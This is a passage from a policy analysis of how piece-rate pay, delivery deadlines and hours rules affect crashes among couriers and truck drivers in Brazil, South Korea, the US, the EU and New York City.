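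이 and 박 (2012), of the Korea Labor Institute, link the decision to another death that month. A young man about to start university was riding back to the shop after a delivery when he collided with a bus whose driver had ignored a traffic signal. He no longer had a customer's deadline to meet, so his death is weak evidence that the guarantee was dangerous, although a rider may hurry back for the next order. The government responded to such crashes with safety campaigns and promoted helmet use, while employers continued to compete on speed.

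### Brazil's Law 12.436

Brazil wrote its ban into law in July 2011. Motorcyclists had been the largest group of victims on the country's roads since 2010, according to Senado Federal's *Mortes em motos minam a saúde e a juventude*. The official text, Presidência da República's *Lei nº 12.436, de 6 de julho de 2011* (2011), prohibits companies and individuals who employ or contract motorcyclists from setting up practices that encourage them to go faster, "such as":

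- offering prizes for meeting targets for the number of deliveries or services
- promising customers that they need not pay if the goods or service arrive late
- setting up contests between motorcyclists to increase the number of deliveries or services

The law predates most delivery apps, but much of it fits them well. It covers firms that contract riders as well as those that employ them, so a platform cannot avoid it just by showing that riders are self-employed. A platform might still argue that it only connects riders with restaurants and does not contract them. The table compares common practices with the law's wording, which a court could read differently.

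| Practice | How it fits the wording |
|---|---|
| A bonus for 35 deliveries in a week | Clearly a prize for a delivery target |
| A free meal if the order is late | Clearly banned |
| A discount if the order is late | Not listed, but similar enough that a court might include it |
| Better access to work for riders who complete the most orders | Arguably a contest |
| Extra pay for working at peak times | Not listed, and it may encourage longer hours more than speed |
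| Ordinary per-delivery pay | Not listed, although faster riders earn more per hour |

Per-delivery pay is the largest gap in these bans. Suppose a platform replaces a R$70 bonus for completing 35 deliveries with an extra R$2 per delivery. A rider who completes 35 earns the same as before and no longer has a strong reason to rush the last few, but can still earn more per hour by finishing each order faster.

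Fines range from R$300 to R$3,000, with the maximum for repeat offenders and firms that disguise a banned practice. The law does not specify whether a bonus scheme counts as one offence or as one for each rider. For a scheme with 10,000 riders, the maximum fine would total R$3,000 if it counts as one offence and R$30 million if it counts as one for each rider. There is little public evidence that the authorities have fined platforms on either basis.

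Bonuses remain common. *Nota Técnica sobre o PLP nº 152/2025* (2026), by Brazil's federal labour prosecutors (Ministério Público do Trabalho), cites official survey results in which more than half of app drivers and couriers say that incentives, bonuses and promotions influence their working hours. These results don't prove that platforms are breaking the law, because the answers concern hours and may include payments that don't depend on the number of deliveries.

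The effect on crashes is unknown, and missing accident reports help explain why. iFood, a Brazilian food-delivery platform, told prosecutors that it does not file official work-accident reports for couriers, according to the *Decisão de Tutela Provisória de Urgência* (2026) of the 2ª Vara do Trabalho de Salvador, a labour court. In an inspection report, 47.6% of the workers interviewed said they had had an accident at work in the previous 12 months, but the court warned that these workers did not represent couriers nationally.

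The court ordered iFood to preserve its accident data and to release its records on individual cases to injured couriers and certain others, including unions and public authorities. iFood's insurer also has a database of reported accidents, though the insurance generally covers couriers only during a delivery. With access to both, researchers could compare crashes per delivery in weeks with and without a bonus. They would need to account for demand and weather, because platforms may offer bonuses when the roads are busiest or wettest.

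### South Korea's rule on delivery times

South Korea's safety rules now bar firms from limiting delivery times so tightly that they cause accidents. The rule is one of the protections under Article 78, headed "Safety Measures for Delivery Persons" in Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Occupational Safety and Health Act*. The country rewrote the Act in January 2019, and Article 5 extends duties under it to those who broker deliveries, so the rule can apply to a platform that does not employ its riders.

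Earlier law gave riders little protection. The Korea Labor Institute (2012) noted that the Act's article on safety measures did not mention work done on roads. Many riders also worked for businesses with fewer than five employees, which were exempt from some duties, such as safety training.

The Korean rule restricts the time limit itself, as a pace limit does, but sets no number. An inspector therefore has to judge whether a particular time limit was short enough to cause accidents, whereas Shanghai's 30-minute minimum for short trips can be checked against an order record. Research on time pressure provides no obvious threshold, since even mild pressure made crashes much more likely in the experiment by Pawar and colleagues. A strict reading of the rule could therefore prohibit almost any deadline that makes riders hurry, while a lenient one might require proof that the deadline caused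 a particular crash.

Another difficulty for enforcement is that unclear employment relationships make the Act hard to apply to platform couriers, according to 이 and 정's study of couriers' attitudes to safety, *플랫폼 배달종사자의 안전인식이 중대재해에 미치는 영향 연구* (2023). There is little public evidence of penalties under the delivery-time rule.

Accidents among platform couriers have increased, according to 이 and 정, but so has the number of couriers. The number of delivery workers in South Korea rose about 23%, from 349,000 in 2019 to 428,000 in 2021. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Five out of Ten Delivery Workers Were in an Accident* reports on a survey of 1,628 delivery workers, published in November 2020. More than half had had an accident in the past year, and many worked ten hours a day, six days a week. The survey, which included minor accidents, shows how common accidents were after the Act's revision, but not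 whether they had become more or less common.

Researchers could get a better measure by dividing accident-insurance claims by the number of deliveries. Matching each claim to the time the app allowed for the order would also show how the risk of injury changes as deadlines get shorter, and could give inspectors the threshold the rule lacks.

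## Limits on truck drivers' hours and the electronic logging mandate

US law limits how many hours a truck driver may drive, and since December 2017 most long-distance drivers have had to use a device that records those hours automatically. Drivers then broke the hours limits much less often. But crashes did not fall among the small carriers most affected, and police and inspectors cited their drivers more often for speeding and other unsafe driving. The most likely reason is that carriers pay most long-distance drivers by the mile, so drivers who can no longer work extra hours can still earn more by driving faster.

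### The hours-of-service rules

Congress passed the law behind the limits in 1935, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). Federal rules have restricted interstate truckers' hours since 1937, and truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded them ever since when money was at stake, as *‘Data Driven’ Review* puts it. About 3.4 million truck and bus drivers now work under hours-of-service rules. For trucks carrying goods, the main limits are:

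- **Driving time.** A driver may drive for up to 11 hours after 10 consecutive hours off duty.
- **The 14-hour window.** All of that driving must take place within 14 hours of coming on duty.
- **Breaks.** After 8 hours of driving, the driver must stop driving for at least 30 minutes.
- **Weekly hours.** A driver may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days if the carrier operates every day. Taking 34 consecutive hours off resets this count to zero.

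The 11-hour limit, the 14-hour window and the 34-hour restart date from January 2004. Before then, drivers could drive for only 10 hours at a stretch, but time off duty during the day did not count towards their limit on working time. The 14-hour window normally keeps running while a driver eats, sits in traffic or waits for a warehouse to unload the truck. This prevents very long days, but a long enough delay reduces the time left for driving.

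The restart lets drivers average more hours a week than the weekly limit. A driver who works 14 hours a day reaches 70 hours after five shifts. Those shifts and the rests between them take 110 hours, and a 34-hour restart brings the cycle to 144 hours, or six days. A driver who repeated this cycle would average nearly 82 hours of work a week.

### Driving time, time awake and crashes

Truck driving is dangerous work. Truck transportation had 28.3 on-the-job deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2018, eight times the average for all occupations. In 2017, crashes involving large trucks killed 841 truck occupants and 3,920 other people.

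Nobody knows how many of these crashes fatigue caused. By one estimate, tired drivers are involved in up to 20% of truck and bus crashes, but a National Academies panel concluded that the evidence could not support a reliable figure. Investigators have no test for tiredness like the breath test for alcohol, and the Congressional Research Service says they hesitate to record fatigue as a factor because they might have to defend that judgement in court.

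Studies that follow drivers through the working day avoid some of this problem. Blanco, Hanowski and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Driving, Non-Driving Work, and Rest Breaks on Driving Performance in Commercial Motor Vehicle Operations*, put cameras and sensors in the trucks of 97 drivers. Crashes, near-crashes and similar events became more frequent as the day went on, and less frequent in the hour after a break. The 11th hour of driving was not measurably worse than the 10th. Jovanis, Wu and Chen (2011), in *Hours of Service and Driver Fatigue*, compared the logs of drivers who had crashed with those of drivers who had not. Among drivers who carried small shipments for several customers at once, the odds of a crash rose after the sixth hour and were highest in the 11th. Both studies support some limit on the working day, but their results differ on whether the 11th hour, the last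 one permitted, is especially dangerous.

Fatigue depends on how long a driver has been awake as well as how long they have been driving. Dawson and Reid (1997), in *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment*, kept 40 people awake and tested their hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours they performed about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, and after 24 hours, about 0.10%. Fatigue also varies with the time of day and is usually worst between 2 and 6 a.m.

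Hours-of-service rules limit time awake only indirectly. In 2014 a truck driver hit a limousine bus carrying the comedian Tracy Morgan, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four other people. The driver had driven his own car for 12 hours from Georgia before starting his shift in Delaware, and even a perfect record of his working hours would not have included that journey. Sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing and makes sleep less restful, affects at least a quarter of commercial drivers, compared with about 5% of the general population. Ten hours off duty may not be enough for them to recover.

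### Evaluations of the 34-hour restart

In July 2013 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the agency that regulates trucking safety, tightened the restart rule. Drivers could use a restart only once every seven days, which reduced the maximum average week from about 82 hours to 70. Each restart also had to include two periods from 1 to 5 a.m., so that drivers would get two nights' sleep. Carriers objected that the overnight requirement would put more trucks on the road in morning traffic.

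The agency had some evidence for the second requirement. In a field study of 106 drivers, those whose restart included only one night had more lapses of attention on a reaction test than those whose restart included two. But Congress suspended both restrictions in December 2014 and ordered a larger study, in which researchers at Virginia Tech followed more than 200 drivers. The restrictions did not return after the Department of Transportation reported in 2017 that drivers who followed the stricter rules had no demonstrable advantage in safety, fatigue or health.

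This result concerns the details of the restart and doesn't establish whether weekly limits work. Evaluations of hours rules can disagree because an extra night's sleep may improve performance on a reaction test without reducing crashes enough for a study of a few hundred drivers to detect, particularly if the rule also moves driving into busier hours.

### The logging mandate and its forecast

For decades drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. Some drivers told researchers and officials that they had to break the rules to meet their dispatchers' schedules. In 2012 Congress required electronic logging devices, which connect to a truck's engine and record driving time automatically, but the mandate did not change the limits on drivers' hours.

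FMCSA forecast in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. It valued the crash reductions at $572 million a year, less than a third of the rule's $1,836 million annual cost. The rule's expected benefits exceeded its costs mainly because the agency also counted $2,438 million in paperwork savings.

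The agency also banned carriers from using the devices to harass drivers. It defined harassment as using information from the device in a way that the carrier knows, or should know, would lead a driver to break the hours limits or drive while ill or tired. Telling a driver to hurry within the legal hours would usually fall outside this definition. The devices must also have a mute function so that messages do not wake a driver in the sleeper berth.

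Before the mandate, FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014) compared trucks with and without electronic recorders at 11 carriers, across 15.6 billion miles of driving. Trucks with recorders had 53% fewer violations of the driving limits and an 11.7% lower crash rate, but their rate of preventable crashes was only 5.1% lower. If the recorders worked by keeping tired drivers off the road, preventable crashes should have fallen by more than other crashes. The researchers adjusted for the carrier, the year, the type of route and other safety equipment, but the two groups of trucks may still have differed in other ways, such as the particular routes they drove.

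The study also found no statistically significant difference in fatigue-related crashes or in crashes serious enough for federal records, because it included too few of either. Most of the data came from larger carriers that had chosen to install recorders, so the results were weak evidence of how a self-employed driver would respond to a device the government required.

### The natural experiment of 2017–18

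The mandate took effect on 18 December 2017, and strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them, but small carriers had mostly waited. The University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* describes how Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller used this difference to study the mandate. They analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. They compared smaller carriers with eight large ones that already used the devices, using a difference-in-differences method like the one applied to insurance claims at California employers.

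Drivers complied much better with the hours limits after the mandate took effect. *Has Technology Made Highways Any Safer?* (EHS Today, 2019) reports that the most serious violations, such as falsifying a log or exceeding the daily driving limit, fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began and by more than 50% under strict enforcement. The table gives the share of inspections that found such violations. The figures for all carriers come from Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication.

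| | Before the mandate | Light enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All carriers | 6% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Independent owner-operators | 10.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Owner-operators, drivers who own their trucks, improved the most in percentage points but still broke the rules more than twice as often as the average carrier. The researchers suggest that roadside inspections are so infrequent that some drivers still find breaking the rules worth the risk.

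Safety did not improve in the same way. The next table compares unadjusted weekly averages from roughly the first eight months of 2017 with the same months of 2018.

| | Owner-operators | Carriers with 2–6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-driving violations | Up 43.4% | Up 18.6% | Up 6.5% |
| Crashes | Up 11.6% | Up by a similar amount | Slightly down, within the range of chance |

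Unsafe-driving violations include speeding, following too closely and changing lanes improperly. Owner-operators had 248 of these violations a week in 2017 and 356 in 2018, an increase of 43.4%. Large carriers' violations rose 6.5%, so owner-operators' violations rose about 35% relative to theirs (1.434 / 1.065 = 1.35). The University of Arkansas reports that, after the researchers' adjustments, unsafe-driving violations by single-truck carriers rose by 26%, while their hours violations fell by 43%.

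### How strong is the evidence?

The main weakness of the crash results is that they are counts rather than rates per mile, and strong freight demand in 2018 may have increased the miles driven. The researchers adjusted for total freight volumes, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, and still found no improvement among small carriers relative to large ones. These adjustments can't fully account for extra miles driven by each existing truck. However, the mandate itself should have reduced the miles of drivers who had been exceeding the limits.

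The study also covered only five months of strict enforcement, and drivers and dispatchers may have later learned to plan around the devices. The apparent rise in crashes is therefore uncertain, but a large fall would probably have shown up in the data.

A small fall is harder to rule out. The agency expected to prevent 26 deaths, about 0.5% of the 4,761 people killed in crashes involving large trucks in 2017. Ordinary yearly variation would hide a change of that size in national figures. A comparison that concentrates on the most affected carriers is therefore more useful than the national trend, though even there other changes could hide a modest benefit.

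The University of Arkansas summary argues that the mandate could have made roads less safe, because research links fatal truck crashes much more strongly to unsafe driving than to fatigue. Part of that difference may arise because officers can see skid marks and measure speed but find little evidence of fatigue. The mandate may therefore have prevented more fatigue-related crashes than official records could show, but if so, an increase in other crashes among small carriers must have offset much of the gain.

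Critics told the researchers to look at fatigue-related crashes instead. Balthrop replied that these are difficult to measure, and that violations show more clearly how drivers behave because crashes also depend on the road, the traffic and other people (Lockridge 2022, *ELD Mandate*). That is reasonable for a study of behaviour, but it leaves the mandate's effect on injuries less certain than its effect on speeding.

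### Vigillo's reading of the speeding data

Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, reached the opposite conclusion about speeding. He told CCJ, a trucking magazine, that speeding violations across the industry were dramatically lower in the eight months after April 2018 than in the eight months before. Bryan thinks drivers slowed down because carriers often bought the logging device as part of a larger system that also shows the office a truck's speed. He did not dispute the finding on crashes.

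Both could be partly right. A manager at a large fleet may see the data and call a driver who speeds, but an owner-operator has no manager. In the industry total, a fall at large fleets could then outweigh a rise among single-truck carriers. This does not fully explain the disagreement, because the academic study found more unsafe-driving violations even at large carriers.

The choice of months may explain more of the difference. Vigillo compared August through March with April through November, so its two periods covered different seasons, and the mandate had already been in force for more than three months of the first. The academic researchers compared the same months in two consecutive years and used a comparison group, so their method is better for judging the mandate's effect on small carriers. Bryan's figures are still a reason not to assume that every fleet responded in the same way.

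Official data are inconclusive. FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects* reports that the share of driver inspections that found an hours violation fell from 1.19% in December 2017 to 0.52% in November 2018. These figures are much lower than the researchers' because the two sources count violations differently. FreightWaves' *DOT*, an article on the Department of Transportation's own review, reports that the official share had risen to about 0.77% by December 2021. The share of drivers with speeding violations also rose, from 4.45% in 2018 to 5.07% in 2023.

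In that review, the department told Congress that it could not isolate the mandate's effect on safety. The government had suspended hours limits for some loads during the pandemic, changed the limits in 2020 and introduced a national database of drivers' drug and alcohol violations. Any of these could have affected crashes. The department did cite one benefit for drivers, some of whom said the devices had stopped dispatchers from forcing them to work beyond their legal hours.

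### How a limit on hours can increase speed

A driver with a 600-mile trip and 11 hours to drive it needs to average 55 mph. The 14-hour window leaves three hours for everything else, so a short wait at a warehouse does not affect the required speed. A longer one does:

required speed = miles / the smaller of 11 and (14 − hours not driving)

| Hours spent waiting, loading and resting | Hours left to drive | Average speed needed for 600 miles |
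|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 11 | 55 mph |
| 4 | 10 | 60 mph |
| 5 | 9 | 67 mph |
| 6 | 8 | 75 mph |

If the driver spends five hours at loading docks, nine hours are left, and the driver must average 67 mph. Ramps, hills and traffic slow the truck, so the driver would have to go faster than that on open road. A truck at 67 mph has about 50% more kinetic energy than one at 55 mph and needs about 50% more braking distance, not counting the distance it travels while the driver reacts.

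With a paper logbook, the driver could also record a shorter wait, drive for the full 11 hours at 55 mph and finish 16 hours after starting. That was illegal and meant driving while tired, but it did not require speeding. The electronic device makes it much harder to falsify the wait, so the driver must either speed or stop short of the destination.

Drivers paid by the mile lose money when they stop and, like couriers paid per delivery, earn more by going faster. At an illustrative rate of 60 cents a mile, a driver who keeps to 55 mph for nine hours earns $297, while one who averages 67 mph earns about $360. Balthrop described the pressure to Lockridge as a "hard stop on the day", with a dashboard device showing a driver that only 20 minutes remain.

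The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that delays at loading docks cost drivers $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year in lost earnings, or about $1,300 to $1,500 each. The Department of Transportation's inspector general estimated in 2018 that a 15-minute increase in the average time trucks spend at a facility raises the expected crash rate by 6.2%. That estimate combines all causes, including tiredness from waiting and loading, and speeding afterwards.

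Delays can also explain why small carriers reacted most strongly. Scott told FreightWaves that large carriers often leave an empty trailer at a warehouse and drive away with a full one. Small carriers can't afford spare trailers, so their drivers wait while workers load or unload the truck. Dispatching software that treats all 11 driving hours as available would overestimate how far these drivers can safely go.

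The device does not prevent unrecorded work either, because it logs driving automatically but the driver still enters the rest of the day. FMCSA therefore requires carriers to keep documents such as delivery schedules and payroll records to check the time drivers spend working but not driving. A driver who falsely records a five-hour wait as time off does not extend the ordinary 14-hour window, but keeps five hours out of the weekly total and can then work longer later in the week.

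Paying drivers for the time they wait would give them less reason to speed without lengthening their workday. Minimum freight rates, which some governments have adopted for safety reasons, might do the same.

### Driving time and pay in the European Union

EU law limits driving time more tightly and also restricts how carriers may pay drivers. The main limits are in Regulation (EC) No 561/2006, which the EU amended in 2020.

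| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Daily driving | 11 hours | 9 hours, or 10 hours twice a week |
| Break from driving | 30 minutes after 8 hours | 45 minutes after 4.5 hours |
| Daily rest | 10 hours | 11 hours, which a driver may cut to 9 up to three times between weekly rests |
| Longer limit | 60 hours on duty in 7 days or 70 in 8 | 56 hours of driving in a week and 90 in two weeks |
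| Weekly rest | Optional 34-hour restart | Normally 45 hours, with shorter rests allowed under conditions |

Article 10 of the regulation forbids carriers from paying drivers according to the distance they travel, the speed of delivery or the amount of goods they carry if the payment could endanger road safety or encourage drivers to break the rules. The ban also covers bonuses and wage supplements. The 2020 amendment added speed of delivery to the article. The article applies to a carrier's own employees and to drivers supplied to it by another firm, but it may not cover a self-employed driver who charges a customer for each load.

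The European pay clause seems meant to prevent payments like the 60 cents a mile in the 600-mile example, which rewards a driver for making up five lost hours by speeding. But the clause does not ban all pay by distance, so an inspector has to show that a particular payment endangers safety or encourages violations. South Korea's rule on delivery times creates the same kind of difficulty. Brazil's ban on prizes for couriers is easier to apply because it names the practices it forbids. There is little public evidence on how often European authorities enforce the pay clause or whether it has reduced crashes.

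Article 10 also makes carriers, their customers and freight forwarders responsible for agreeing schedules that let drivers obey the limits, so a customer that insists on an impossible arrival time can share the blame. In the United States, carriers, shippers, receivers and brokers similarly may not pressure drivers to violate federal safety rules, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026). Neither provision would necessarily cover a schedule that was realistic until loading or unloading ran late.

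EU law also requires heavy trucks to have speed limiters set to no more than 90 km/h (56 mph), a safeguard that does not depend on proving anyone's motives. A driver with a working limiter could not average 67 mph, whatever the pay system, but could still follow other vehicles too closely or drive too fast on smaller roads. The United States does not generally require limiters on trucks, and in 2025 its government withdrew a proposal to require them. Balthrop told Lockridge that limiters might also have unintended effects, such as angering car drivers stuck behind two slow trucks.

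These differences make it hard to judge the pay clause by comparing crash rates in Europe and the United States. The two places also differ in road design, distances between cities and how their governments count crashes.

### US rules and pilot programmes in late 2026

Since the mandate, US regulators have mostly made the hours rules more flexible. In 2020 FMCSA began requiring the 30-minute break after eight hours of driving instead of eight hours on duty, and gave drivers up to two more hours to finish in adverse driving conditions. Drivers can now do other work during the break, so a half-hour wait at a dock can count. According to Overdrive's *Study*, the agency also let drivers with a sleeper berth split their ten hours of rest into periods of seven and three hours, as well as the older eight and two. Neither period counts against the 14-hour window.

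Two pilot programmes would go further. One would let drivers split their ten hours in any combination, provided they spend at least five consecutive hours in the sleeper berth. The other would let them pause the 14-hour window once, for between 30 minutes and three hours. FMCSA says the pause could include time waiting at a pick-up or delivery.

The second programme addresses delays at the dock. In the 600-mile example, a three-hour pause would extend the window from 14 hours to 17. After a five-hour delay, the driver would have 12 hours left, enough for all 11 permitted hours of driving, and the required speed would fall from 67 mph to 55.

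The pause also lengthens the driver's day, so the driver could still be at the wheel 16 or 17 hours after starting work, and would have been awake for even longer. In Dawson and Reid's experiment, people who had been awake for 17 hours performed as if they had been drinking. A nap during the pause would help, but a driver could also spend the pause helping to unload the truck. The programme could therefore reduce speeding but increase fatigue.

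FMCSA completed small trials of two programmes in 2026 and plans to expand both in 2027. Nine drivers from three carriers took part in the flexible sleeper berth trial for six weeks. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Rethinking the clock* that in October the agency published plans for collecting data from participants in both programmes.

Researchers will learn little from crashes alone. Large-truck drivers were involved in 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2023, according to *Large trucks*, by the US road-safety institute IIHS. A programme with 1,000 drivers who each covered 100,000 miles a year would average about one fatal crash a year. Researchers will need to measure speed, hard braking, sleep and alertness instead, and compare days with and without a pause for the same driver. Volunteers who want more flexible hours may also be better than other drivers at judging when they are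 tired.

FMCSA also waived the driving limits and the logging-device requirement for certain fertiliser deliveries until 26 August 2026. The waiver covered 35 states and allowed up to 16 hours of driving in any 24, according to Overdrive's *Fertilizer haulers across 35 states get HOS, ELD relief*.

A second waiver, for drivers carrying petrol and diesel, runs from 16 September to 16 December 2026. These drivers may operate for up to 16 hours in 24, instead of the usual 14, according to *Trump Administration Eases Truckers' Driving Hours Amid Fuel Crisis* (2026), a report by the US radio station Hallelujah 95.5. They must rest for at least six hours in a sleeper berth, or eight if the truck has no separate sleeping area. Carriers must report any crash within two business days.

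The crash reports could help show how much risk the longer days add if the agency also collects the hours and miles driven under the waiver. For the fertiliser deliveries, the agency waived the logging devices as well as the hours limits, so it lost an automatic record of how long many of the drivers had driven.

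## Pay floors as a safety measure: New York couriers and truck drivers in Australia and South Korea

New York City has set an hourly minimum for delivery couriers since December 2023, and their average earnings have more than doubled. No published figures show that fewer of them get hurt, and many say they still rush because they fear losing their accounts. The evidence from trucking is mixed. Crashes fell at one large US carrier after a big pay rise. Australia's minimum rates for self-employed truckers lasted only two weeks, and the two sides in South Korea drew opposite conclusions from three years of minimum freight rates.

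### Why higher pay might prevent injuries

A pay floor leaves deadlines and working hours alone and changes what a worker gains by hurrying. A courier's income has two parts:

hourly earnings = pay for time + (pay per order × orders per hour)

Only the pay for orders rises with speed. If a courier earns $20 an hour entirely from orders, completing 10% more of them adds $2. If $15 of the $20 is pay for time, the same increase in orders adds 50 cents.

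Abreu Plasencia, Cohen and colleagues (2022) argue that unpaid waiting pushes couriers to take risky jobs. A courier who earns nothing until the next order has a strong reason to accept it, even in a storm or on a road they would rather avoid.

But low pay may not cause the crashes. Firms that pay well may also maintain their vehicles better and attract more careful drivers. British riders employed by restaurants reported fewer collisions than app riders, but the two groups differed in other ways besides how they were paid.

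A pay floor could shorten or lengthen couriers' hours. A courier who needs $800 a week has to work 57 hours at $14 an hour but 29 at $28. A courier with no fixed goal may work longer at the higher rate because each hour pays more. Firms can also respond to a pay floor by giving work to fewer people or by demanding more from those they keep.

### Injuries in New York before the pay floor

In June and July 2022, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) contacted nearly everyone who had delivered for a restaurant app in the city in late 2021, an estimated 123,000 people. According to DCWP's *A Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers in NYC* (2022), about 6.5% gave usable answers, and a random third of the questionnaires included questions about safety. Researchers at the City University of New York (CUNY) analysed the answers of 1,650 people who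 were still delivering by e-bike, moped or car. About 22% reported an injury at work and 21% an assault, according to CUNY SPH's *Study reveals higher injury and assault rates* (2024).

The survey counted injuries that led to missed work, loss of consciousness or medical care, and any injury from an assault. It asked about couriers' whole time on the apps, so 22% is not an annual rate. It left out people who had stopped delivering, some perhaps because of an injury, but couriers who had been hurt may have been more willing to answer.

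Two-thirds of the couriers relied on delivery as their main or only job, and they fared much worse.

| | Main or only job | Side job |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injury | 27.6% | 10.3% |
| Reported an assault | 25.3% | 11.7% |

After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, language and experience, injuries were 2.4 times as common among dependent couriers. Adjusting for vehicle type reduced the ratio to 2.0, and adjusting for weekly hours reduced it to 1.6. Dependent couriers' higher injury rate was therefore partly due to working longer hours and more often riding two-wheeled vehicles. The remaining gap could reflect pressure to earn, but the survey did not measure other possible causes, such as working at night.

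The gap was clearest among car drivers, where dependent workers were about twice as likely as others to report an injury. Among e-bike and moped riders, dependent workers were only 29% more likely to report one, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that dependence adds to the danger is therefore weakest for the workers most at risk, since these riders had more than twice the injury rate of car drivers.

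Pay also can't explain every injury. About 40% of the 343 couriers who reported an assault said it had injured them. That is about 137 people, or 38% of everyone who reported an injury. Removing the reason to hurry would do little to protect couriers from thieves who attack them for their e-bikes.

### How New York calculates the minimum

A 2021 New York City law required the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to study couriers' pay and then set a minimum. The department found that couriers earned $14.18 an hour, half of it from tips. Their expenses came to $3.06 an hour, so without tips they kept $4.03.

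DCWP first proposed a rate of $23.82: $19.86 in basic pay, $2.26 for expenses and $1.70 because couriers had no workers' compensation insurance. Like India's levy on turnover, the $1.70 gives an app little reason to prevent injuries. Sherry Baron, a physician who worked on the CUNY study, said that if couriers were employees, companies would have a financial incentive to provide training and safety equipment and make routes safer.

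The city adopted a lower rate and phased it in. The minimum started at $17.96 and reached $21.44 in April 2025. That final step was $19.96 plus inflation, according to New York City's *Mayor Adams Announces Full Minimum Pay Rate for App-Based Restaurant Delivery Workers* (2025). The minimum has also covered grocery couriers since January 2026, and it rose to $22.13 in April 2026, according to DCWP's *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers*.

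Apps can comply in two ways, as Seyfarth's *New York City Enacts Various Laws Regulating App-Based Delivery Platforms* (2026) explains. These are the rates from before the April increase:

- **Pooled pay.** Each courier gets at least $21.44 for every hour spent on trips. The app's total pay to all couriers must also reach $21.44 for every hour they are logged in, including waiting.
- **Trip pay.** Each courier gets at least $35.73 for every hour spent on trips, and the app owes nothing for waiting.

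Under the pooled method, an individual courier is not guaranteed pay for their own waiting time. Suppose two couriers each log in for ten hours, and one spends eight hours on trips and the other four. At $22.13 an hour, the app owes them $442.60 in total. It must pay the first at least $177.04 and the second at least $88.52, which leaves another $177.04 to divide between them. If the app pays that money as a bonus for each delivery, couriers still have a reason to hurry.

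Paying for trip time removes much of that reason to rush. The table shows how much more a courier earns per hour by finishing a 20-minute trip in 16 minutes. The fixed fee of $11.91 equals 20 minutes' pay at $35.73 an hour.

| How the app pays | Next order ready at once | Ten-minute wait for the next order |
|---|---|---|
| $11.91 per delivery | 25% more | 15% more |
| $35.73 per hour of trip time | No change | 8% less |

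A courier on trip pay who hurries and then has to wait loses money, because the time saved on the road becomes unpaid waiting time. Tips restore some of the incentive to hurry because customers pay them per delivery. With an average tip of $3.66 and no waiting, the faster courier in the second row would earn 6% more.

The two methods cost an app the same when couriers spend 60% of their logged-in time on trips, since $21.44 / 0.6 = $35.73. Above 60%, pooled pay is cheaper. Apps using it therefore save money by keeping couriers busy and limiting how many can log in.

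### How the apps responded

Apps used to let couriers log in whenever they liked. After the pay minimum took effect, the apps began scheduling shifts and capping the number of couriers who could work at once. Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024, time spent waiting for orders fell 39% and time on trips rose 15%, according to New York City (2024). Chamber of Progress (2026), a technology lobby group, reports that Uber Eats at one point had more than 27,000 people on its waiting list.

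The group says the policy "locked out" over 42,000 workers. Streetsblog NYC (2026) points out that the group's supporters include Uber, DoorDash, Grubhub and Instacart. Worker groups reply that the apps chose to block people. In 2024 Uber called the law a "job killer" because the city had 12,000 fewer couriers. Streetsblog NYC (2024) found that some of the remaining couriers could not reach the minimum because of confusing scheduling rules. Both sides agree that the rationing happened but disagree about who is to blame.

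Chamber of Progress calculates that deliveries per courier-hour rose about 58% between early 2022 and the second quarter of 2025. DCWP had forecast a similar increase, from 1.6 to 2.5 deliveries an hour. This doesn't prove that couriers ride faster. If they had previously split their time evenly between trips and waiting, the changes in the city's figures would have raised the share spent on trips from 50% to 65%. That alone would allow 31% more deliveries an hour at the same speed. Couriers would also spend 31% more time in traffic per logged-in hour, so injuries per hour could rise even if every trip were as safe as before.

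Uber and DoorDash also moved the tipping option to after checkout. According to Streetsblog NYC (2026), the average tip fell from $3.66 to 93 cents within a week and later to 76 cents, while tips averaged $2.17 on apps that kept the old design, such as Grubhub. DCWP (2026) put the total loss at more than $550 million. The change cost couriers money, but it also made their income depend less on the number of deliveries. A city law has required a tipping option at checkout since January 2026. By July, couriers' total earnings were $27.32 an hour, up from $10.48 before enforcement of the minimum began, according to DCWP's *Delivery App Report*.

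In July 2026, *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay* (Lebowitz, 2026) reported that large apps and intermediaries were getting around the minimum pay rule. Couriers who work through such firms may still face the same incentives as before the rule, even though it appears to protect them.

### The fear of losing access

DCWP's October 2026 review concluded that the minimum had raised wages but that couriers still took risks because they feared being deactivated or temporarily locked out of scheduling shifts. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) describes some of the complaints behind this finding. DoorDash told one driver he "wasn't driving his car fast enough" before it deactivated him. When another worker messaged the delivery app Relay that a car had hit him, Relay replied that it was sorry and would deactivate his account.

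Higher pay may make this threat stronger, giving apps that rate couriers on speed more power over them. For someone who works 40 hours a week and can't find other work, a week's lockout cost about $419 at the old average earnings and now costs about $1,093. Documented's *Delivery Worker Union Leader Injured on the Job* (2026) cites a 2024 report by Workers' Justice Project, a labour group, which found that couriers who feared deactivation were working longer and moving faster.

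The fear is partly about control over working time. In an autumn 2025 survey of 763 gig workers across New York State, 70% said the app controlled when, where and how much they worked (City & State, 2026).

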